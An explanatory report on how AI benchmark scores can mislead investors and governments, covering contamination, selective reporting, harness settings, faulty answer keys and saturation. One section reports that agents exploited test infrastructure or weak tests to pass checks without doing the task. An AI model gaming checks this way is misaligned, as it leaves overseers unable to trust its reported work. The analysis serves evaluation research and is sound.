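# How unreliable AI capability benchmarks mislead investors, governments and beliefs about an AI race

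## What capability benchmarks are and who acts on the scores

An AI capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. Aspen Digital, which publishes technology primers for journalists and officials, likens benchmarks to standardised school tests. Most benchmarks pair prompts with expected answers, so anyone who has both can give a model the prompts and mark its replies.

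Benchmark scores have influenced AI funding for decades. In 1987 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a speech-transcription test on which the leading AI methods did no better than simple statistical ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) counts that result among the causes of an "AI winter", about 25 years in which interest and funding declined sharply. The same article credits another benchmark, ImageNet, with the revival, after a neural network easily beat its rivals at classifying images in 2012. People who read the scores now include investors valuing AI companies and officials judging how close a rival country is, though few of them see the test questions.

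### From question to percentage

GPQA Diamond is a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions, or *items*, in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, and there is some support for the "Google-proof" part. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, reports on its page *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that skilled non-experts scored 34% even with web access, while experts with PhDs scored 65%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a UK government library of test software, lists 69.7% for the experts. The 65% figure is probably lower because it covers the full GPQA set of 448 questions, which includes the Diamond items.

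In a sample question from Inspect Evals, two quantum states last for 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model has to choose the energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ electronvolts. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is roughly Planck's reduced constant (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds) divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. The energy difference must be larger than that, and only 10⁻⁴ is, so the model should reply "A".

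The software marks the letter right or wrong, with no credit for working, and the score is the share of right answers. A model that gets 190 of the 198 questions right scores 96.0%, the figure in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its flagship model of September 2026. Random guessing would score about 25%, and each question is worth half a percentage point. If the 198 questions represent a much larger pool of possible questions, the score has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/198), where p is the share of right answers. At 96% that is about 1.4 points. OpenAI's table lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, so Astra's lead was one or two questions, well within the standard error.

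The percentage also depends on the *test set-up*, which is everything around the model during the test, including prompts, tools, software and the limit on how much text it may generate. In December 2025 Inspect Evals recorded 65.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, measured the older GPT-5 at 84.5% on the same benchmark. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to know that much less science than its predecessor. It finished all 198 questions in about two minutes, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70, so GPT-5.1 probably did very little reasoning before choosing each answer. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance out of it *elicitation*, and when elicitation is weak, the model looks worse than it is.

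Several other terms recur in disputes about scores. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's items or answers, or close copies of them, so the model may answer correctly from memory. The makers of a *held-out test* keep its items from developers and the public to prevent this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one such scheme, which the US standards agency NIST announced in July 2026. A *self-reported score* is one that the model's own developer publishes. *Saturation* occurs when the best models score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because the test had become saturated. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability that people take it to measure.

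### The route of a score

Developers usually publish scores first in their launch posts, to win customers and attention. In one such post, OpenAI introduced Astra as the most intelligent model in the world and reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. OpenAI disclosed in a note under the tables that each score is the maximum at any effort level, and in a footnote that it ran ARC-AGI-3 with its own software and two changed settings. Further down, the post lists Astra at 61.2 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, below three models from its competitor Anthropic.

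Independent evaluators want numbers they can compare across companies. ARC Prize, the foundation that built ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra with two kinds of software, or "harnesses". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface and leaves the model to decide what to write down for later. With the second, an adapter that preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, the score rose to 99.9% and the run cost less. Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

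The higher figure is not necessarily inflated. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the complaint has some merit, since paying developers can use those settings. A uniform set-up makes comparisons between companies fair but can hide the best that a model can do. That detail is most easily lost at the evaluator's stage, but ARC Prize kept it by publishing both results with labels. The foundation also said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

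Independent tests do not routinely show that developers have inflated their scores. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results for eight leading models with figures that the developers had published or endorsed. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. The comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per company, so it does not establish that self-reported scores are accurate in general, but it is some evidence against assuming that they are inflated.

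Leaderboards, the public rankings of models by score, serve people who want to know quickly which model is best. Many combine several tests into one index, which hides the differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from many benchmarks. Astra led overall with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Fable 5.1 also led overall on Artificial Analysis' index, so which company was ahead in September 2026 depended on the index.

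Index scores also shift when the compilers change how they calculate them. Astra scored about 61 on Artificial Analysis' index at launch. By November it scored roughly 57, judging by Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which ranks it level with a cheaper model that has 57 points. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index in the meantime, so someone who compared the two scores without checking the version would wrongly conclude that Astra had got worse.

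Reporters need a short figure and something to compare it with, and many compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison without a caveat. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. Sol would also have scored higher with OpenAI's settings, perhaps three times as high if the July result carries over. Reporters could have included this detail even in a headline, as Buntz (2026) did by mentioning both the higher result and the adapter behind it in the headline of *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

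Investors and government officials act on benchmark scores, but they care little about puzzle games themselves. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes what they hope to learn. Investors want to know whether the leading developers are far enough ahead to earn back what they spend on data centres. For governments, the gap between American and Chinese models also matters geopolitically. The scores usually reach these readers without the test set-up or the margin of error, and often without a description of the tasks. Readers who don't know what the tasks were may mistake a high score for the ability to do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

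Official guidance does not yet help these readers much. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose comment period closed in March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluations were only beginning to emerge. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, explicitly excludes interpreting results from its scope.

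### Three questions for a claim

*Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), tells officials to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a company says that its model is capable of "graduate-level reasoning" and cites a high score on GPQA, a science test with four answer options per question. The brief calls reasoning a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly. Arithmetic accuracy, by contrast, is a criterion, because it can be measured by counting correct sums. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a high GPQA score mostly supports the claim that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim competence in specialised science generally,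 the company needs more evidence, because GPQA contains no medicine or engineering and no open-ended answers. The researchers find the claim of general reasoning largely unsupported. To support it, someone would have to show that the questions cover different types of reasoning, that the scores agree with those on other established tests, and that success carries over to problems outside science, such as logic puzzles.

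The brief describes its grading as subjective, and the grading may be slightly too strict. Epoch AI observes that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across seemingly unrelated fields. So a high GPQA score, at least before the test saturated, was some evidence that a model would do well on other benchmarks. The strength of that evidence depends on why the scores correlate, which Epoch leaves open. Models may have something like the general factor that IQ tests detect in people. Or companies may be improving their models in many fields at the same time, but separately, in which case a GPQA score would be a poor guide to any field they had neglected.

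The same three questions apply to claims that models are weak. Sous (2026) found in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of physics problems rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after physicists corrected faulty answers and repaired or removed flawed questions. The lower score partly reflected errors in the test, so anyone who cited it as proof that models struggle with advanced physics overstated the weakness.

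Salaudeen and colleagues go further and assert that the gap between what benchmarks test and what people claim based on them is already driving misguided policy and investment, but they do not name a bad decision that resulted from it. Their most concrete case is Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which, as they describe it, uses benchmark performance to classify the risk of AI systems. This example shows that a government relies on benchmark scores, but not that doing so has caused harm.

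### Race beliefs

Benchmark scores matter more when the person reading them is thinking about a rival. A *race belief* is a decision-maker's estimate of how close a rival is and how harmful it would be to fall behind. Benchmarks help people judge how close a rival is, often through estimates of how many months one country's models are behind another's. They provide almost no information about the harm of falling behind, which a decision-maker has to judge on other grounds.

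An *escalatory race belief* is a race belief strong enough to make its holder cut safety work or take hostile measures. A minister who thinks a rival trails by two years can wait for a slow safety evaluation, but may skip it if told the gap is eight weeks. The belief may be accurate, since rivals sometimes are close. A score that understates a rival's capabilities could cause a different kind of harm by making a government complacent.

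An error in a test changes a decision about money or security if it alters the comparison the decision depends on, nobody corrects it first, and the person deciding would have acted differently on the right number. The size of the error is not enough to determine this. The two harnesses put Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 37 points apart, yet ARC Prize counted both as the best scores any model had achieved, so an investor who only wanted to know which model led that benchmark would have reached the same answer from either. On the general indexes, a few points and a different choice of tests were enough to change the leader.

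## How a score can rise without the ability rising

The crudest way to inflate a score is to publish a false one, and leading developers do not seem to do this much. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own reruns and found that the published scores were only 0.7 points higher on average. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, Epoch could have missed a small exaggeration by any one company, but probably not one of ten points.

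But Epoch's rerun gave the same questions to the same models, so a model that had memorised the answers would have done equally well both times. Scores that developers report honestly and other people can reproduce can therefore still be too high, and these are a bigger and harder problem than false reporting.

### Contamination

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, and benchmark questions are often on the web too, sometimes with their answers. Nobody has to cheat for a model to see them. Let c be the share of a benchmark's items that the model saw in training, p its accuracy on items it has not seen, and m its accuracy on items it has. Then:

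observed score = (1 − c)p + cm

Suppose a model saw 25% of a benchmark's items in training and answers 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 95% = 68.75%. If the items it saw are no easier than the rest, it would have scored 60% without contamination, which added 8.75 percentage points.

The amount added is c(m − p), so it shrinks as models get better. A stronger model with p = 90%, and the same c and m, would gain only 1.25 points and score 91.25%. The two models' scores would then be 22.5 points apart, although the true gap is 30 points. Contamination can therefore distort a comparison even if every model was trained on the same test items, because it raises the weaker model's score more. Anyone who uses the benchmark to judge how far a rival has to catch up could underestimate the distance.

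The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The original SWE-bench contained many faulty problems, so OpenAI had 1,699 of them reviewed by three engineers each and kept 500. But the projects are public, and so are their programmers' original fixes.

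OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the retirement. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required solution details that the problem description did not specify. One set of tests, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

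Flaws like these lower scores on their own, but combined with contamination they reward memory, because a model that has seen the original fix can reproduce the function name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. Those 31 problems, out of 500, are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI does not report how many of them earlier models had also solved, so they may explain little of that rise, but 31 additional remembered fixes would be enough to produce a rise of that size.

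OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more systematically. It had GPT-5 question three models (a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem over 15 turns, varying its approach, while another model judged how much the replies revealed. For some problems, each of the three could recite the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Gemini did so for one problem from little more than its ID number. This shows that c was above zero for all three models. OpenAI published no estimate of c or of how many points it was worth, so nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the formula.

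The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. That may be right, but OpenAI reported that it first noticed the contamination in its own models.

Developers still publish scores that they suspect. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside a coding score to warn of evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 included a similar footnote. Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding benchmarks, in which models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on those least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Contamination may not explain all of the difference, because problems that resemble a lot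 of existing code may also be easier.

### What detection misses

A developer can search its own training data for benchmark items. Outsiders usually can't, so they have to look for signs in the model's behavior that it was trained on them. If a model recites a benchmark answer when questioned, it was probably trained on that item, but a failure to recite the answer proves little, because a model can learn from an item without being able to quote it.

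Other detection methods check for subtler signs, such as a drop in accuracy when someone rewords the questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten methods on models that reason at length before they answer. When researchers contaminated a model before it had learned to reason this way, the methods could initially detect the contamination, but further training on clean material could hide the evidence. Contaminating a model that was already an advanced reasoner left little evidence from the start.

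Contamination can also enter through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for right answers instead of giving it text to imitate. The best detector in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) achieved an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a higher contamination score to a randomly chosen item the model has seen than to one it hasn't, so random guessing would achieve 0.5. With enough items, a detector like this might still give reasonable grounds to suspect a whole benchmark, but it is too weak to identify which items to remove. Both models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and detection may work better or worse on the largest ones.

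A more dependable check compares a model's accuracy on items its developer could have seen with its accuracy on similar items the developer could not have seen. This requires someone to have withheld some items from the developer.

### The dispute over o3 and FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very difficult original math problems, and kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not train on them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while other models solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

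The following month, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know this. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. The quoted words in the title are from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies' claims, who was describing how OpenAI had presented o3.

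Then, in April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. The lower score has more mundane possible explanations than OpenAI having trained on the problems. Crouse (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's o3* that both the model and the test had changed since December. Epoch adds in the notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used more powerful software around the model or let it compute for longer. OpenAI may also have tested it on 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

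According to Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of at least 25% and one of 10% or less. Epoch's result was close to the lower score, but the higher one became the headline figure. Glazer did not know how OpenAI had got the higher score.

None of this rules out contamination, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch later wrote a harder set, Tier 4, and OpenAI can see 28 of its 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs. It solved five of the 20 hidden problems (25%) and three of the 28 visible ones (11%), whereas memorisation would have produced a higher rate on the visible ones. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because eight problems are not many and GPT-5 Pro is a different model from o3.

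A developer with access to a test can also benefit without training on it, by running the test on many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best.

### Choosing which results to publish

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, measures each with a standard error of 10 rating points, and publishes only the highest score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the truth, so the winning variant will look about 15 points better than it is. Publishing only the highest score creates this bias even though each individual measurement is unbiased. The expected gain is about 6 points with two variants and about 22 with 50.

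The same thing happens when a developer runs one model at several settings and reports the best result, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Luck usually adds less to the score in this case, because all the runs use the same questions and a lucky draw of questions helps every setting alike.

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of Astra's launch post and found that OpenAI had also changed it after publishing it. Astra's own score on the hardest FrontierMath problems stayed at 97.6%, but the score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% within about three hours, then to 83% the next day. Astra's lead was therefore about 10, 20 or 15 points, depending on when someone looked. OpenAI said that most evaluations have a few points of noise and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes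 favoured Anthropic, including higher scores for two of its models on a healthcare test, so this does not look like a consistent effort to flatter Astra. The changes do give an idea of how much room a company has for choice in the scores it reports.

The effect of choosing is easiest to study on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 15 points above another wins only about 52% of the votes between them, but that lead can move it up several places in the ranking.

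Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entered the same model twice on LMArena's leaderboard without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The organisers objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference is ordinary noise, because the scores' margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. They are right, but a developer who can publish the higher score and drop the lower one can use that noise to get a better score without improving the model.

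There is more dispute about how much developers gain in practice. Singh and colleagues estimated in a simulation that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, according to their summary, but their main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replied that the result depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. By the arithmetic above, a gain of 11 points from 50 equally good variants implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes.

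LMArena is probably about right on the effect of luck alone. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the variants, so the developer would have found one that is better at winning votes. LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model, but whether it is good depends on what else the winning variant does well.

The researchers also complained that only some companies benefited. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. LMArena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as it had the capacity for. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides had something at stake.

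### Training aimed at a test's format

Meta's 27 variants came before the release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The version Meta entered on the public leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version people could download was a different one, and it ranked well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when the organisers tested it, according to AINews' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

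LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI. Meta had put the word "experimental" in the model's name, which gave little indication of this customization.

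The rating was accurate in a narrow sense, because voters did prefer those answers. But many people read Arena's ranking as a list of the most capable models, and a model that pleases voters in a short chat is not necessarily better at mathematics or programming. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can tell how much of the high rating came from this tuning and how much from picking the best of 27 variants, because the private variants' scores were never public.

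Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much training on Arena's data improves a model's results. They trained versions of a model with the same budget but different amounts of Arena data, and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard involves no human voters and so cannot stand in for Arena. Singh and colleagues note that the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, but a correlation among ordinary models might not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the two. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that training can target a test's format than that training on Arena data would double a model's win rate with human voters.

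Meta denied in 2025 that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores. Yann LeCun, who was leaving as the company's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview covered by The Decoder that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That would be another case of selection, with the team picking the best-scoring model for each test. Epoch AI did roughly reproduce one of Meta's figures, measuring Llama 4 Maverick at 67% on GPQA Diamond, within the margin of error of the 69.8% that Meta had reported.

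Arena has since changed its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it differs. A score based on votes from before the release stays marked as preliminary until there are enough new votes. New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because a variant that was lucky the first time is no more likely than any other to be lucky again, but they don't correct for voters' fondness for long answers and emoticons. Arena also still lets developers test several variants in private and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every result and cap the number of variants, for example at three.

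### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. A program usually scores the agent's work by checking something easy to verify, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. If the check can succeed while the task is unfinished, an agent can get the point without doing the work. This doesn't require anything like an intention to deceive, because developers train agents partly by rewarding them when such checks succeed, and a shortcut gets the same reward as a real solution.

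*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report by METR, an independent evaluator, on leading models that exploited the test's infrastructure or visible test cases instead of completing the task. The survey treats these as examples under particular conditions, not as an estimate of how often this happens.

More ordinarily, a score can rise because lenient tests accept incomplete work. When OpenAI retired the coding test SWE-bench Verified, it recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. About five months later, it withdrew that recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Human reviewers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, while an automated review put the figure at 4.1%. Weak tests of this kind could therefore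 have added at most 9.4 percentage points to any model's score, or 4.1 if the automated review is right. Other broken tasks had overly strict tests or descriptions that left out requirements, which lower scores.

Even so, the best score on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Most of these could be tasks with weak tests, which a model can pass without a complete fix. For the rest, the model must have guessed or remembered what the description left out. Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret prevents models from remembering them, but an agent can still exploit a weak test it has never seen. To find those cases, a person or another model has to read what the agent wrote. OpenAI's audit did this by reviewing the models' attempts alongside the tests that had graded them.

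## Faulty questions, score ceilings and tests of the wrong thing

A score could mislead even if the developer trained on none of the test's items, published every result and made sure its agents took no shortcuts. The answer key may be wrong. The test may be too easy or too short to separate the models people want to compare, or its questions may have little to do with the ability readers care about.

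### Wrong answers in the key

Epoch AI had expert mathematicians review each FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity. It also had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about one problem in 20, similar to ImageNet's error rate. Epoch later reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

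Even the 10% estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. The final count, after a human review, was higher. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch's page for the corrected version released that June, reports that 42% of the problems had contained errors.

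| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Few of the first reviewers can have solved every problem from scratch, which is probably why they missed so many errors.

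Wrong answer keys put a limit on the score that even a perfect model can reach. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key and a the share of questions the model really gets right. If the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, then:

observed score = (1 − e)a

If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 90%, and a model that really gets 80% right scores 72%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 18, but their order stays the same. A score well above 90% would be suspicious, because the model must have reproduced some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps from memory.

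Epoch's reasoning shows how much can depend on e. By the time of *Less than 70 percent*, models had solved 57% of the problems. Allowing for errors in 10%, Epoch concluded that about 20% were likely to be out of reach for models at the time. But 42% of the problems were faulty. If the solved problems were all sound, only 1% of the test was both sound and unsolved. The true share was probably larger, because not every error changes the answer and models may have solved some of the faulty problems. Still, Epoch had very likely underestimated how close models were to the top of its test.

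Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Epoch's announcement, reports that the corrected version raised scores across the board and left the rankings similar. Its most striking example is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose Tier 4 score rose from about 35.4% in April to 72.5% in June. Digital Applied attributes most of this to the corrections, but they could explain a rise that large only in the most favourable case. The April score equals 17 of the 48 private problems in the old version. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven problems that Epoch removed, and all 12 corrections had turned a wrong mark into a right one, it would have ended with 29 of 41, or 71%. More likely, some of the rise came from luck or a different test set-up.

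### Using AI to check the tests

AI models can now check far more questions than people could. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, along with their answers and grading software. The agent looked for unclear instructions, missing tools and unfair or incorrect marking. It found major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks and minor faults in another 15.1%.

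The share of tasks with major faults ranged from 13.2% in math and 14.1% in coding to more than 41% in medical and safety benchmarks. Math questions usually have a single answer that a program can check, whereas safety tests often rely on another model's judgement. The low rate for math is compatible with the 42% for FrontierMath, because an auditor can spot a missing condition by reading the problem but may have to solve a very hard problem to find that its listed answer is wrong.

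When the researchers removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work. Some models also changed rank. Part of the rise may be spurious, because an AI auditor may mistake a difficult task for a badly specified one, and removing difficult tasks also raises scores.

The reliability of the 25.7% figure depends on the auditor's accuracy. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had separately fixed 21 faults, and the auditor found 14 of them (67%). When the researchers checked 11 of its other findings by hand, eight held up fully (73%). If those rates applied everywhere, the false alarms and missed faults would nearly cancel out, and the true share would be about 28%. On a science benchmark with a list of known faults, the auditor caught 83% of them, but only 41% of its findings matched the list. Those rates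 would imply a true share of about 13%, half the reported figure, though the list may be incomplete.

Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes how a Stanford University team used statistics on models' scores to find questions that unusually many models got wrong. The team had a language model explain what might be wrong with each question, then passed the flagged questions to people for review. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had demonstrable flaws. In one, the correct answer was "$5" and the software marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. HAI says up to one in 20 "benchmarks" are seriously flawed, but it evidently means questions, since it counts tens of thousands of benchmarks across several datasets.

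Corrections can also change how models rank. After one benchmark was revised, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. HAI does not give the scores, but if they were close, correcting a few questions could have caused that rise.

A search that starts from questions models got wrong will mostly find faults that lower scores. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it also looked mainly at problems its model had failed. Neither method would readily find a question whose answer key contains the same wrong answer most models give, or a check so weak that every model passes it. So when scores rise after a benchmark is repaired, some of the faults that inflate scores may remain.

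Audits can also be faulty. One common kind rewords a benchmark's questions and treats a drop in the score as a sign that the model never had the skill. A bug in the software that rewords the questions or re-marks the answers can cause the same drop, and readers can't detect it from the published numbers, so outsiders need to be able to inspect individual questions and answers. An ongoing source of reviews could also help. Epoch launched one called Benchmark Reviews in October 2026, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents it as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

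### Ceilings

Even a test with perfect answer keys can become saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. They compared the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error (SE) of the difference between them:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

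When the top five models' scores are close together relative to the noise, R is near zero and the index is near one. The researchers called a benchmark highly saturated if its index was at least 0.7 and very highly saturated if it was at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, so to keep the largest from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. A test with 198 questions therefore counts as if it had 14. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-best scores 85%, the index is 0.85, which is high saturation. With all 198 questions counted, it would be 0.10, which is low. When the researchers tried the full count on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to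 least saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how the benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure how close the top scores are to 100%, so a benchmark with five models stuck at 30% would count as saturated too. The researchers call this stagnation, but acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

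The researchers found that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks from the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only four private tests. The researchers advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. Similar saturation in private and public tests is also what one would expect if models are really improving, because secrecy stops models from memorising the answers but not from learning to solve the problems.

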